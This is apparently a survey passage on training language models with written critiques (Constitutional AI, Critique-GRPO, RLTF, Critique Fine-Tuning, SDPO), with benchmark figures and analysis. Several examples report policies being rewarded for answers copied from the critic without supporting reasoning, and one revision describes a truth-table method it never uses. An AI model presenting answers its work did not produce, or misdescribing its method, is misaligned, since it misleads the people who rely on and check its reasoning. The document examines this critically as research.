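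The method starts with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then follows a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and writes that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be against the law. Next, it follows a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against breaking in and gives those reasons.

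The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on answers to about 183,000 prompts. Each round used one of 16 principles, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers. Unlike ILF, this stage did not select the best revision.

To test whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise their answers without writing a critique first. A separate model trained on human judgments rated how harmless the results were. Critiques improved the ratings for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many critiques by the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's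 reasoning easier to inspect.

One likely reason for this result is that the critiques contained no outside information. The same model wrote the answer, the critique and the revision, and the instruction to revise already described what to remove. A human comment on a summary, by contrast, can identify an omission that the model missed. The test compared only the revisions, not models trained on them, so it doesn't show whether critiques would have made a difference after fine-tuning.

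In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. Those choices are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Human judges found the model from the first stage less harmful than the original helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments about harm. After the second stage, they found it less harmful than either of those two models. Constitutional AI's best results therefore depended on comparisons as well as critiques, as ILF's did.

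### Fixed data and discarded failures

ILF and the first stage of Constitutional AI both build a set of revisions and then fine-tune on it. As the model improves, it stops making some of the old mistakes and makes new ones that the data doesn't cover. ILF allows for further rounds of comments, but Scheurer and colleagues found that three rounds of 100 comments each did no better than one round of 300. A fresh model trained on the pooled revisions from all three rounds won 55.6% of comparisons with the single-round model. They suspect that the model trained on the rounds in sequence had forgotten some of what it had learned.

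ILF trains the model only on the revisions it selects, so the model also learns nothing from the failed ones. In the coding experiment, 39% of the tasks yielded no working program, so they were not used in the final training. Later methods, including Critique-GRPO and RL from Text Feedback, address both problems by including revisions in reinforcement learning.

### Labelling answers with their feedback

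Failed answers can also be useful without a revision. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback in the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. The model learns to give good answers after favorable reviews and bad answers after unfavorable ones, so in use the developer puts a favorable review before every question.

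This method has a Bayesian reading too. If c⁺ is a favorable review, the trained policy should approximate

π(y | x, c⁺) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c⁺ | x, y)

where π_ref is the original model. Suppose it writes a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and that the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The two products are 0.18 and 0.04, so a model asked for an answer that is "correct and clear" should be right 82% of the time. It doesn't need a comment on its new answer, only a description of the kind of answer the developer wants.

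Luo and colleagues tried this on mathematics with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using reviews written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On 500 problems, the original model scored 63.8%. The trained model scored 68.5% with a favorable review in the prompt and 17.1% with a very unfavorable one. Training on bad answers had therefore taught the model to write them on request, without making its answers worse when the prompt asked for good ones.

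Training on a fixed set of reviewed answers helped only a little. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone gave 30.4%. The researchers then added an online stage, in which the model repeatedly wrote answers with a favorable review in the prompt, received new reviews, and trained on those answers paired with the new reviews. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% that GRPO reached with numerical scores from the same reviewer. Most of the gain came from collecting new answers and feedback during training, which the earlier methods had largely not done.

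When the favorable reviews praised answers for being concise, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed reviews that mentioned length. The fixed data left out any problem that the original model answered incorrectly all eight times, so in that stage, as in GRPO, the model could not learn from the hardest problems.

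## Critique-GRPO: adding revisions to reinforcement learning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed Critique-GRPO, which adds revisions to reinforcement learning, after finding that ordinary GRPO had stopped improving their models. The policy receives new critiques throughout training and learns from both its failed attempts and the corrected ones.

### Questions that GRPO could not solve

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions. Its validation accuracy levelled off at about 45%, and training on eight times as many questions hardly raised it. Given four tries at each of its training questions, the trained model failed all four on 29% of them. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that writes long traces, failed all four on only 3.75%.

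Such questions produce all-wrong groups, so more GRPO would not help much. To find out whether critiques could, Zhang and colleagues had each model revise its failed answers after reading one of three kinds of comment. The simplest only says that the solution is incorrect. Another adds the true final answer. The most detailed is a step-by-step critique by OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically about 700 tokens long, which judges each step and often suggests a better approach. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

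| Comment | Correct revisions | Questions rescued |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.09% | 7.05% |
| "Incorrect" and the true answer | 1.98% | 6.88% |
| Step-by-step critique | 36.47% | 55.37% |

A question counts as rescued if the model corrected at least one of its four answers. The 7% for "incorrect" is roughly what the model could achieve by trying again. The step-by-step critiques did far better, even though GPT-4o wrote a usable one for only 60% of the failed answers. Giving the true answer made no difference, although the model could have got full marks by copying it.

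Qwen3-8B benefited less. Given step-by-step critiques, it corrected its answers to 20% of the questions it had failed, compared with 8.67% when told only that an answer was incorrect. It had failed only about 150 questions, and these were presumably harder.

### Why it helps to know where the error is

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of detailed critiques with an argument about search. Suppose a solution has L steps, each step has S options, and only one sequence of steps is right. A reward of 0 rules out a single sequence, so the learner may have to try nearly all Sᴸ of them. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can keep everything before it and try another option at that point, which takes at most about L × S tries. If the critique also supplies the correct step, about L tries are enough. With ten steps and five options per step, there are 9,765,625 possible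 sequences to search using rewards alone, compared with about 50 tries when critiques locate the error and 10 when they also correct it.

The formal version uses the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts is never enough to determine how good the next one will be. This dimension grows exponentially with L when the learner sees only rewards, and linearly when critiques locate the first error.

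This result depends on the strong assumptions that the critic always finds the first mistake and that the learner keeps the correct steps and changes only the wrong one. The learner also starts with no idea which options are promising, whereas a pretrained model already favors plausible steps. Most mathematics problems also have many valid solutions, so the real difference is much smaller than the example suggests. The learner in the argument may need a new critique for every step, but the models in the experiment revised each answer only once.

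The argument also concerns finding the answer to one problem with a critic's help. Whether the policy can then solve other problems without a critic depends on how training uses the revisions.

### The algorithm

For each question, Critique-GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of answers. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
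2. GPT-4o writes a step-by-step critique of each answer. If its verdict disagrees with the program's, it has to write another.
3. If all the answers are wrong, the policy revises them with the critiques in view, and the program scores the revisions.
4. A small number of revisions join the group, with correct ones taking priority.
5. The policy trains on the enlarged group, with one baseline for first attempts and revisions alike.

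The pseudocode differs slightly from this description, since it has the policy revise every answer and not just those in all-wrong groups.

Suppose the policy fails eight times and then writes one correct revision. The average reward is 1/9, or about 0.11, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failed attempt gets −0.11. Without the revision, every attempt would have had an advantage of 0. If every revision is wrong too, all the advantages remain 0 and the policy still learns nothing from the question.

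In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used seven first attempts and one revision, which makes the advantages 0.875 and −0.125. Each group had eight responses, as in ordinary GRPO, but the policy had to write several revisions to get the one it kept. When they used a larger share of revisions, up to one for every first attempt, the policy's entropy jumped late in training and its accuracy fell.

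The policy has to learn the revision without the critique in view, and some of the most important tokens may then have a low probability. Critique-GRPO therefore passes each revision token's probability p through a shaping function:

f(p) = p / (p + γ), with γ = 0.1

Training then adjusts the weights in proportion to the advantage times the slope of this function, which comes to

change in weights ∝ A × γp/(p + γ)² × ∇ log π

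The middle factor is 0.083 for a token with a probability of 0.01, 0.25 for one at 0.1, and 0.09 for one at 0.9. If training used p itself in place of f(p), the three factors would be 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, and training would mostly reinforce tokens the policy was already likely to write. The shaping function gives the most weight to tokens that are unlikely but possible under the policy. Zhang and colleagues also removed two safeguards that normally keep GRPO's updates small: a limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update, and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

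### Results

The trained models answered the test questions without critiques. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 53.23 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 33.04 | 56.25 |
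| Fine-tuning on correct revisions | 35.21 | 59.45 |
| GRPO | 41.18 | 63.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Critique-GRPO with "incorrect" | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| Critique-GRPO with "incorrect" and the true answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques | 47.08 | 68.26 |

Critique-GRPO beat the better GRPO variant by 4.4 points on one model and 3.8 on the other. The abstract of the final version, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2026), reports much larger gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points for various Qwen models. Those figures appear to be relative to the models before any fine-tuning, so they include the gains GRPO would have achieved without critiques.

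Fine-tuning on correct revisions, which is essentially the ILF recipe, scored about 12 points lower than Critique-GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. It also scored more than 7 points lower than Dr. GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning without critiques. Most of the gap therefore comes from reinforcement learning itself, in which the model makes new attempts and is penalized for wrong ones, rather than from adding revisions.

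The comparison with demonstrations is less fair. Fine-tuning on R1's traces hardly improved Qwen2.5-7B, but the traces covered only 4,000 questions, while DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples. The tests also cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, which may have hurt a model that had learned to write long ones. A method called LUFFY is a closer comparison because it adds one of R1's traces to each GRPO group, where Critique-GRPO adds a revision. Critique-GRPO also takes its shaping function from LUFFY. Zhang and colleagues report that Critique-GRPO outperformed LUFFY too.

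Critiques added little to the training time. Qwen2.5-7B took 245 GPU-hours to train with critiques and 240 without them, and Qwen3-8B took 315 instead of 296, though these figures presumably leave out the computation GPT-4o used to write the critiques.

### How much the critiques contribute

In an ablation, which measures the effects of a method's parts separately, language feedback alone added 0.6 points, while reweighting unfamiliar tokens added 3.1. The critiques still mattered, because the reweighting applies only to revisions, which the model writes in response to critiques. But the results suggest that adding a correct revision to the group achieves little unless the update also concentrates on the tokens that were new to the policy.

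The simplest version of Critique-GRPO supports the same conclusion. With only the word "incorrect" as feedback, it beat Dr. GRPO by 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B, nearly half the full method's 4.5-point lead. That feedback adds no information beyond the reward, so these 2.0 points must come from the second attempts and the changed update rule. The explanations in the step-by-step critiques account for at most the other 2.5 points.

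The content of the critiques did matter, however. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions, the policy's entropy rose sharply and its performance fell. Using longer critiques, of about 2,079 tokens instead of 683, lowered the average score from 47.08 to 46.00, perhaps because the policy had more trouble finding the important points.

The averages also depend heavily on two small tests. AMC 2023 has 40 problems and AIME 2024 has 30, yet each counts as much as MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO solved nine more AMC problems and two more AIME problems than Dr. GRPO. Those eleven problems account for 3.7 points of its 4.4-point average lead. On the other six benchmarks its average lead was 1.0 point, and it was slightly behind on two of them. For Qwen3-8B, the lead on those six was 1.7 points. The models always chose the most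 likely token in these tests, so each problem was in effect a single trial.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Critique-GRPO averaged 77.60 and GRPO averaged 73.68. Without the two small tests, Critique-GRPO still led by about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues did not report Dr. GRPO results for this model.

Another group found smaller gains from Critique-GRPO. In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) trained two other models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem for every method. Critique-GRPO raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 41.08 to 43.39 for Nemotron-H-8B, a base model from Nvidia, and from 68.29 to 69.14 for a 7B model distilled from R1. On AIME 2024, which they ran 64 times to reduce noise, the gains were 0.1 and 0.7 points.

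Their own method, iGRPO, uses no critiques and did better than Critique-GRPO on both models, averaging 45.04 and 69.87. The policy first writes several drafts, and the program picks the one with the highest reward. The policy then reads that draft, writes new answers, and trains only on those. If all the drafts are wrong, the policy gets a wrong draft to improve on, with no explanation of the mistake.

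Hatamizadeh and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they describe Critique-GRPO as having the model write its own critiques, so they may not have used an outside critic. Still, their results raise the possibility that much of the benefit comes from practice at improving an earlier attempt, which does not require a critique.

### Whether the critic passes on its own knowledge

Zhang and colleagues write that they did not use GPT-4o to distil expert knowledge, and its critiques contained no complete worked solutions. But GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer, which its critiques could reveal. Reasoning specific to GPT-4o could enter the training data this way.

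In the Critique-GRPO paper's example of a successful revision, the model had to find the cosine of the angle at the tip of a cone containing a sphere whose surface area equals the area of the cone's base. The model made a mistake early on, using the cone's height instead of the length of its sloping side. It concluded that the tangent of half the angle was 1, which gives a cosine of 0. GPT-4o identified the faulty equation but gave the wrong reason for rejecting it. It then recommended another formula and said the correct answer was 7/25.

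In its revision, the model used the recommended formula but kept the wrong height, and again found a tangent of 1. It then wrote a formula for the cosine and put in 3/4 instead of the 1 it had just found, which gives 7/25. The correct tangent is 3/4, but nothing in the model's working leads to it. The final answer matches, so a program that checks only final answers would give this revision a reward of 1. Training on it would teach the policy to produce a number it could only have got from the critic.

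One example can't show how often this happens. The models rarely used the correct answer successfully when it came without an explanation, so copying probably doesn't fully explain the 55% rescue rate. But when the researchers put full expert demonstrations into the critiques, the models tended to write a concluding sentence and the correct answer without working through the problem. Adding information to a critique can therefore make the revision a worse example to learn from.

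Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the critic had to be a different model. They had Qwen3-8B critique its own answers during training, with the true answers still in its prompt. It averaged 68.13, almost the same as the 68.26 it reached with GPT-4o's critiques, so for this model the improvement did not depend on another model's knowledge. GPT-4o was not much of a stronger teacher here, since it had scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests, while Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% before this training.

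Qwen2.5-7B averaged slightly higher with a critic of only 7 billion parameters than with GPT-4o (47.98 compared with 47.08), even though it started at 13.3% and so might have had more to learn from GPT-4o.

The true answers may have mattered more than the choice of critic. Without them, the self-critique average fell by about two points to 66.09, though nearly all of that drop came from five problems on the AMC and AIME. The policy also judged whether its own answers were right in that run, so both the rewards and the critiques became less reliable. The average was still higher than the 64.46 of Dr. GRPO, which used the true answers for its rewards.

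The same caution applies to the best-known result of the self-critique run. The final abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024. GRPO scored 50.0%, and a figure in the paper shows the self-critique run at 66.7%, but the paper's tables show it at 60.0%. The test has 30 problems, so the gain was either five problems or three. The two scores may differ because of sampling, since the researchers drew answers at random when they measured success over repeated attempts. With 30 problems, the standard error of a 60% score is about nine points, nearly as large as the smaller gain of ten points.

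In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a weaker model write the revisions for Qwen3-8B, after comments that gave only the verdict and the true answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.55 after this training. They compare this with 68.13 from self-critique, but that run used step-by-step critiques. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own revisions after the same short comments, it averaged 66.29, so using the weaker reviser lowered the average by less than a point. The weaker model's revisions led to higher entropy in the policy than self-critique did, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of unfamiliar text matters more than the amount of exploration it causes. The policy still finished about a point above Dr. GRPO, so it may have learned something from the weaker model, provided that a program could pick out the revisions with the right answer.

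## RL from Text Feedback: learning from the second attempt and from the critique's words

Critique-GRPO puts first attempts and revisions into one group and compares them all with the same average reward. Song and colleagues separate the two in RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), a pair of methods for learning from critiques that will not be available when the model is in use. One method trains the policy on its revisions, with the first attempts as the baseline. The other trains the policy to predict the words of the critique, so it can learn from a critique even if the revision fails.

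### Why practice with a critic may not help without one

The obvious approach is multi-turn reinforcement learning. The policy writes a first attempt y₀ from the prompt x₀, then a revision y₁ from a longer prompt x₁ that contains x₀, y₀ and the critique. A program scores both attempts, and training raises the sum of the two rewards. A policy can raise this sum by getting better at using critiques, without improving its first attempts.

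Song and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. After multi-turn GRPO, the policy solved 63.6% of the puzzles on its second attempt but only 35.2% on its first. Ordinary GRPO, with no critic, reached 37.3% on first attempts. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route across a small grid, the multi-turn policy scored 83.6% on its second attempt. Its first-attempt score was 38.4%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary GRPO.

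The pattern didn't hold on Binary Matrix, where the task is to find how far each cell in a grid is from the nearest zero. Multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy there to 95.0%, while ordinary GRPO reached 12.5%.

### Choosing the baseline

The first method, self distillation (RLTF-SD), applies the usual policy-gradient update to the revision but leaves the critique out of the context:

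change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

The revision instructions tell the policy to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt, so that the text makes sense as an answer to the original prompt. The multi-turn updates continue alongside this one.

GRPO would set A by subtracting the average reward of the revisions from each revision's reward. Suppose the policy writes eight revisions, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%, in which case every advantage is 0. About two groups in three therefore produce no update, even though the policy might still fail the same problem without the critique. A more helpful critic makes such groups more common, so the policy learns less from it. In most of the other groups, seven revisions are right and get an advantage of 0.125 each, while the one wrong revision gets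 −0.875, as much weight as the other seven combined.

Song and colleagues prove that, with a correction described below, this baseline only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/N, or 7/8 for a group of eight. But most groups contribute nothing to that average, so all of it comes from the few that do.

RLTF-SD subtracts the average reward of the first attempts instead:

A = r(y₁) − mean(r(y₀))

If two of the eight first attempts were right, the baseline is 0.25 and every correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75, even when all eight revisions are correct. This advantage shrinks only as the first attempts improve. Comparing each revision with its own first attempt instead would make the baseline much noisier, because it would be a single reward rather than an average of eight. It would also give an advantage of 0 to a correct revision whose first attempt was also correct.

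When every first attempt fails, the baseline is 0, and RLTF-SD only imitates the correct revisions, as ILF does. Before training, the policy solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so in about 62% of groups of eight first attempts, all eight would have been wrong. The baseline matters later, when the policy solves some puzzles on the first attempt and training starts to make wrong revisions less likely.

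### The cost of an exact correction

The revisions come from the policy with the critique in view, while the aim is to improve the policy without it. Importance weighting is the standard correction for training on samples from a different distribution. It multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, which for a text of T tokens is a product of T ratios:

W = π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

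With these weights, the average update is exactly the one that would improve first attempts. But each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so small differences compound over a long revision. If each token is slightly less likely without the critique, with a ratio of 0.98, a 300-token revision gets a weight of 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. With a ratio of 1.02, it gets a weight of about 380, roughly 160,000 times as large, so a single revision can dominate the whole batch.

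The problem is worse with real revisions. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues measured an average log ratio of only 0.13 per token, but 142 for a whole answer, which is a factor of about 10⁶². They also tried two ways of calculating the ratios token by token and clipping them to a narrow range around 1. Both made training unstable and gave worse results than leaving the weights out, which is what RLTF-SD does.

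Leaving out the weights changes what the policy learns. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The policy writes the first 20% of the time on its own and 1% after a critique. It writes the second 1% of the time on its own and 60% after a critique. With exact weights, the two solutions influence the average update in proportion to the policy's own probabilities, 0.20 and 0.01. Without weights, the proportions are 0.01 and 0.60, so training pulls the policy towards whatever it writes with a critic's help, even if it already had another way to get the answer.

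This bias is useful when the revision uses a method the policy would rarely have tried, but harmful when the revision depends on something only the critic knew, since exact weighting would have given such text almost no influence. The baseline's theoretical guarantee also depends on the weights. Without them, subtracting the baseline reduces noise but also affects how strongly training encourages right revisions and discourages wrong ones.

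### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modeling (RLTF-FM), asks the policy to play the critic. It shows the policy a prompt and one of its own attempts, asks for a critique, and trains it to predict the one the critic actually wrote:

loss = −Σₜ log π(cₜ | request for a critique, x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the critique's tokens. Training adds this loss, multiplied by 0.2, to multi-turn GRPO. The attempt y is only context, so this loss doesn't directly make a good answer more likely.

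Song and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why it might still help. The first applies when successes are rare. If the policy succeeds with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of a reward-based update is at most √ε in any direction, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε rollouts to find the direction of the update. The policy started at 3.4% on Shortest Path and 0.1% on Binary Matrix, so it would need roughly 30 and 1,000 rollouts, respectively. With critiques, the policy can also learn from each failed attempt.

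The second reason concerns the internal features the model uses both to answer and to criticise. The model may use the same features in all of its few successful attempts, in which case rewards hardly change the others. Predicting a critique can use different features, such as one that represents whether a step follows from the previous one. Song and colleagues prove that critique prediction changes features that rewards barely affect, but only for a simplified model early in training, and assuming the critiques carry information about those features. They do not prove that the changes lead to better answers.

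A policy that can predict critiques can also critique its own answers at test time and revise them. Song and colleagues tried up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Self-critique helped much more after feedback modeling than after reinforcement learning alone, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. They also tried rewarding the policy for self-critiques that led to correct revisions, but on MATH500 this made little difference without feedback modeling.

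### Results without a critic

The critic in the experiments was Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner. It received the problem and the attempt but no reference answer, and wrote a critique of under 200 words that ended with a verdict. The table shows first-attempt results, as percentages for puzzles and mathematics and as scores out of ten for writing.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
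|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on 17,000 problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after training on 103,000 harder problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
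| WritingBench (other writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on puzzles are far too large to be noise, even with 200 test puzzles per task, while the gains on mathematics are a few points. AIME 2024 adds little evidence, because RLTF's best score of 8.8% beat GRPO's 5.8% by only about one problem in thirty.

Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the similarity between training and test tasks, since one program generated all the puzzles of each kind. Their second-attempt scores suggest that the kind of advice the critic gives also matters. On Knights and Knaves, the critic raised the multi-turn GRPO policy's accuracy by 28 points between the first attempt and the second. After feedback modeling it added only 3 points, from 88.0% to 91.0%, so the policy had learned to do nearly as well alone as with help. On MATH500 the critic still added 20 points after feedback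 modeling, from 56.7% to 77.1%, almost the same gain as before any training. A few general rules about not assuming what a character says apply to every logic puzzle, whereas advice on a mathematics problem is often too specific to help with the next one.

The writing results depend on AI judges, and part of the gain on stories required no change to the model's weights. Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to rewrite the prompt and leaves the weights alone, scored 8.25 on LitBench. On WritingBench, which covers subjects from law to advertising, it scored 5.30, below the untrained model. It also barely changed the puzzle scores. Critiques can therefore convey a judge's taste in stories through the prompt, but improving at logic required changing the weights.

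To test whether the explanations mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD did worse with this verdict alone on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With multi-turn GRPO, the type of feedback made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, which would be expected if that method barely transfers critiques to first attempts. They plotted these results as training curves without giving final figures, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from second attempts and how much from the explanations. For Critique-GRPO, the verdict alone accounted for nearly half the lead over Dr. GRPO on one model.

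### What the critiques gave away

The examples Song and colleagues publish show both kinds of help. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the policy declared the destination unreachable, an answer that ordinary GRPO often got stuck giving for every grid. The critic advised checking all four directions from each cell, a rule that works on any grid, but it also listed every cell on the correct route, and the revision followed that route. Revealing the route matters less here because the policy could check each move against the grid in the prompt. Later in training, the policy worked through grids cell by cell on its first attempts.

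In a more worrying example, a mathematics problem came down to adding 54,872 and 1,969, and the policy's first attempt got the sum wrong. The critic supplied the right total, 56,841. In its revision, the policy added the numbers in two steps and got 56,861. It then wrote that it had to be precise and, with no further working, gave 56,841 as its answer. As with the cone problem in Critique-GRPO, the policy received a reward of 1 for an answer its own reasoning had not produced.

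A policy can also imitate the critic's vocabulary without following its advice. In a Knights and Knaves example, the critic objected to circular reasoning and recommended truth tables. The revision described its approach as a truth table and a search for contradictions but contained neither. Training would still reward the revision because it assigned all five roles correctly, even though it didn't derive them.

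Most of this information came from a much stronger model, so the learner might have done just as well by copying that model's solutions. Song and colleagues did not test this. Their comparisons cover GRPO with and without a critic, Feedback Descent, other baselines and weightings, and imitation of the policy's own correct revisions, but none trains the learner on Qwen3-235B's answers. They point out that people can't write demonstrations at scale and that the strongest models have no stronger teacher to copy, which are both good reasons to want methods based on critiques. But the critic in these experiments could have written solutions too. Without a comparison to training on those solutions, the results show only that a strong model's critiques beat rewards alone, and whether they also beat distillation remains untested.

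### Critique Fine-Tuning

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, did make that comparison, for a method close to feedback modeling. They took 50,000 questions and answers, mostly about mathematics, from educational websites and had GPT-4o critique the answers. It judged nearly half of them wrong. The student learned to predict the critique c from the question x and the answer y, by raising log π(c | x, y). Training involved no reinforcement learning or revision. In tests, the student simply answered the question.

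For comparison, the student was trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | Trained on GPT-4o's answers | Trained on GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lead is about 7 points with or without the two tests that have 40 problems or fewer. The greater length of critiques doesn't explain the lead, since short critiques still gave 55.2%. The critiques didn't need to be very accurate. Wang and colleagues read fifty and found mistakes in about a fifth. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o's own answers did.

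Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. Their student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Song and colleagues trained, and their teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On five mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 41.3% before training, 43.7% after training on the teacher's answers, and 41.5% after training on the teacher's critiques. Learning to write critiques also lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 55.6%.

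Kapusuzoglu and colleagues were promoting a different method, in which the student learns from answers the teacher has rewritten after a critique, but the choice of student probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues started with base models that had seen a great deal of mathematics but had little training in answering questions, so almost any sensible training could bring out ability they already had. Their best student even got slightly better at following instructions. A model that already follows instructions can lose more of that ability when trained on 100,000 examples in which the right response is a critique. RLTF-FM may avoid this loss because the policy is also trained on answering throughout. This would also explain why critique prediction helped Llama so much in one study and hardly at all in the other.

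### Whether predicting critiques is distillation

Both methods are distillation if the term means training on a teacher's outputs. The critic writes every token that the student learns to predict, and the loss is the same one used for copying answers. The task differs from copying answers because the student learns how the teacher responds to an answer. In feedback modeling, those answers are the student's own.

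Knowledge can pass from teacher to student this way. One training example for Critique Fine-Tuning includes an answer with the false claim that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o's critique explains that meiosis does. A student that learns to predict this explanation learns some biology from GPT-4o. The five-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggests that the quality of the teacher matters too. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) likewise found that critiques by a stronger model made better training data than a model's critiques of its own work.

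But a transfer of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning on One Problem*, Wang, Nie and colleagues trained models on critiques of many different solutions to a single mathematics problem, which can't have contained much mathematics the models hadn't already seen. This training still improved reasoning more than reinforcement learning on one problem did, and it used a fifteenth to a twentieth of the computation.

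Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, used no stronger model as a teacher. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted programming tasks and wrote an account of each attempt, covering an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and the lesson to draw. It then trained only on the words of these accounts, with the attempts as context. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, a difference of only six problems.

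The training also affected correct and incorrect steps differently. Light and colleagues had another model label the steps in a set of earlier attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. Under GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. So a model's explanation of what it did can change what it does next, even though the training never targets the actions directly.

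Their evidence that the model can learn tasks it could not do before is weaker. They picked tasks that the model had failed 64 times out of 64, and after training on one of them alone, it succeeded 1.75% of the time. A model that already had that success rate before training would still fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time.

Training a model to write critiques does not automatically teach it to improve its own answers by critiquing them. When Wang and colleagues had their best student criticise and redo its answers, it scored 77.9% on one benchmark, compared with 78.8% when it simply answered under the same sampling settings. It sometimes missed mistakes, sometimes rejected correct solutions, and often failed to fix the errors it found. The student had learned to write critiques but had never practised acting on them, whereas the RLTF policy had practised both.

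## Self-Distillation Policy Optimization: re-scoring an answer after reading the feedback

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs only the policy's first answer, whereas Critique-GRPO and RLTF also have the policy write a second one. The policy answers the prompt and receives feedback. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in that answer with the feedback in its prompt, and training uses the difference between these probabilities and the original ones.

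### From feedback to token advantages

With f standing for the feedback, SDPO lowers this sum:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The dot stands for every token that could come next. The policy without the feedback is the student, and the policy with the feedback is the self-teacher. Each update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

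Hübotter and colleagues prove that this is a policy-gradient update in which every possible next token a has its own advantage:

Aₜ(a) = log [ π(a | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(a | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

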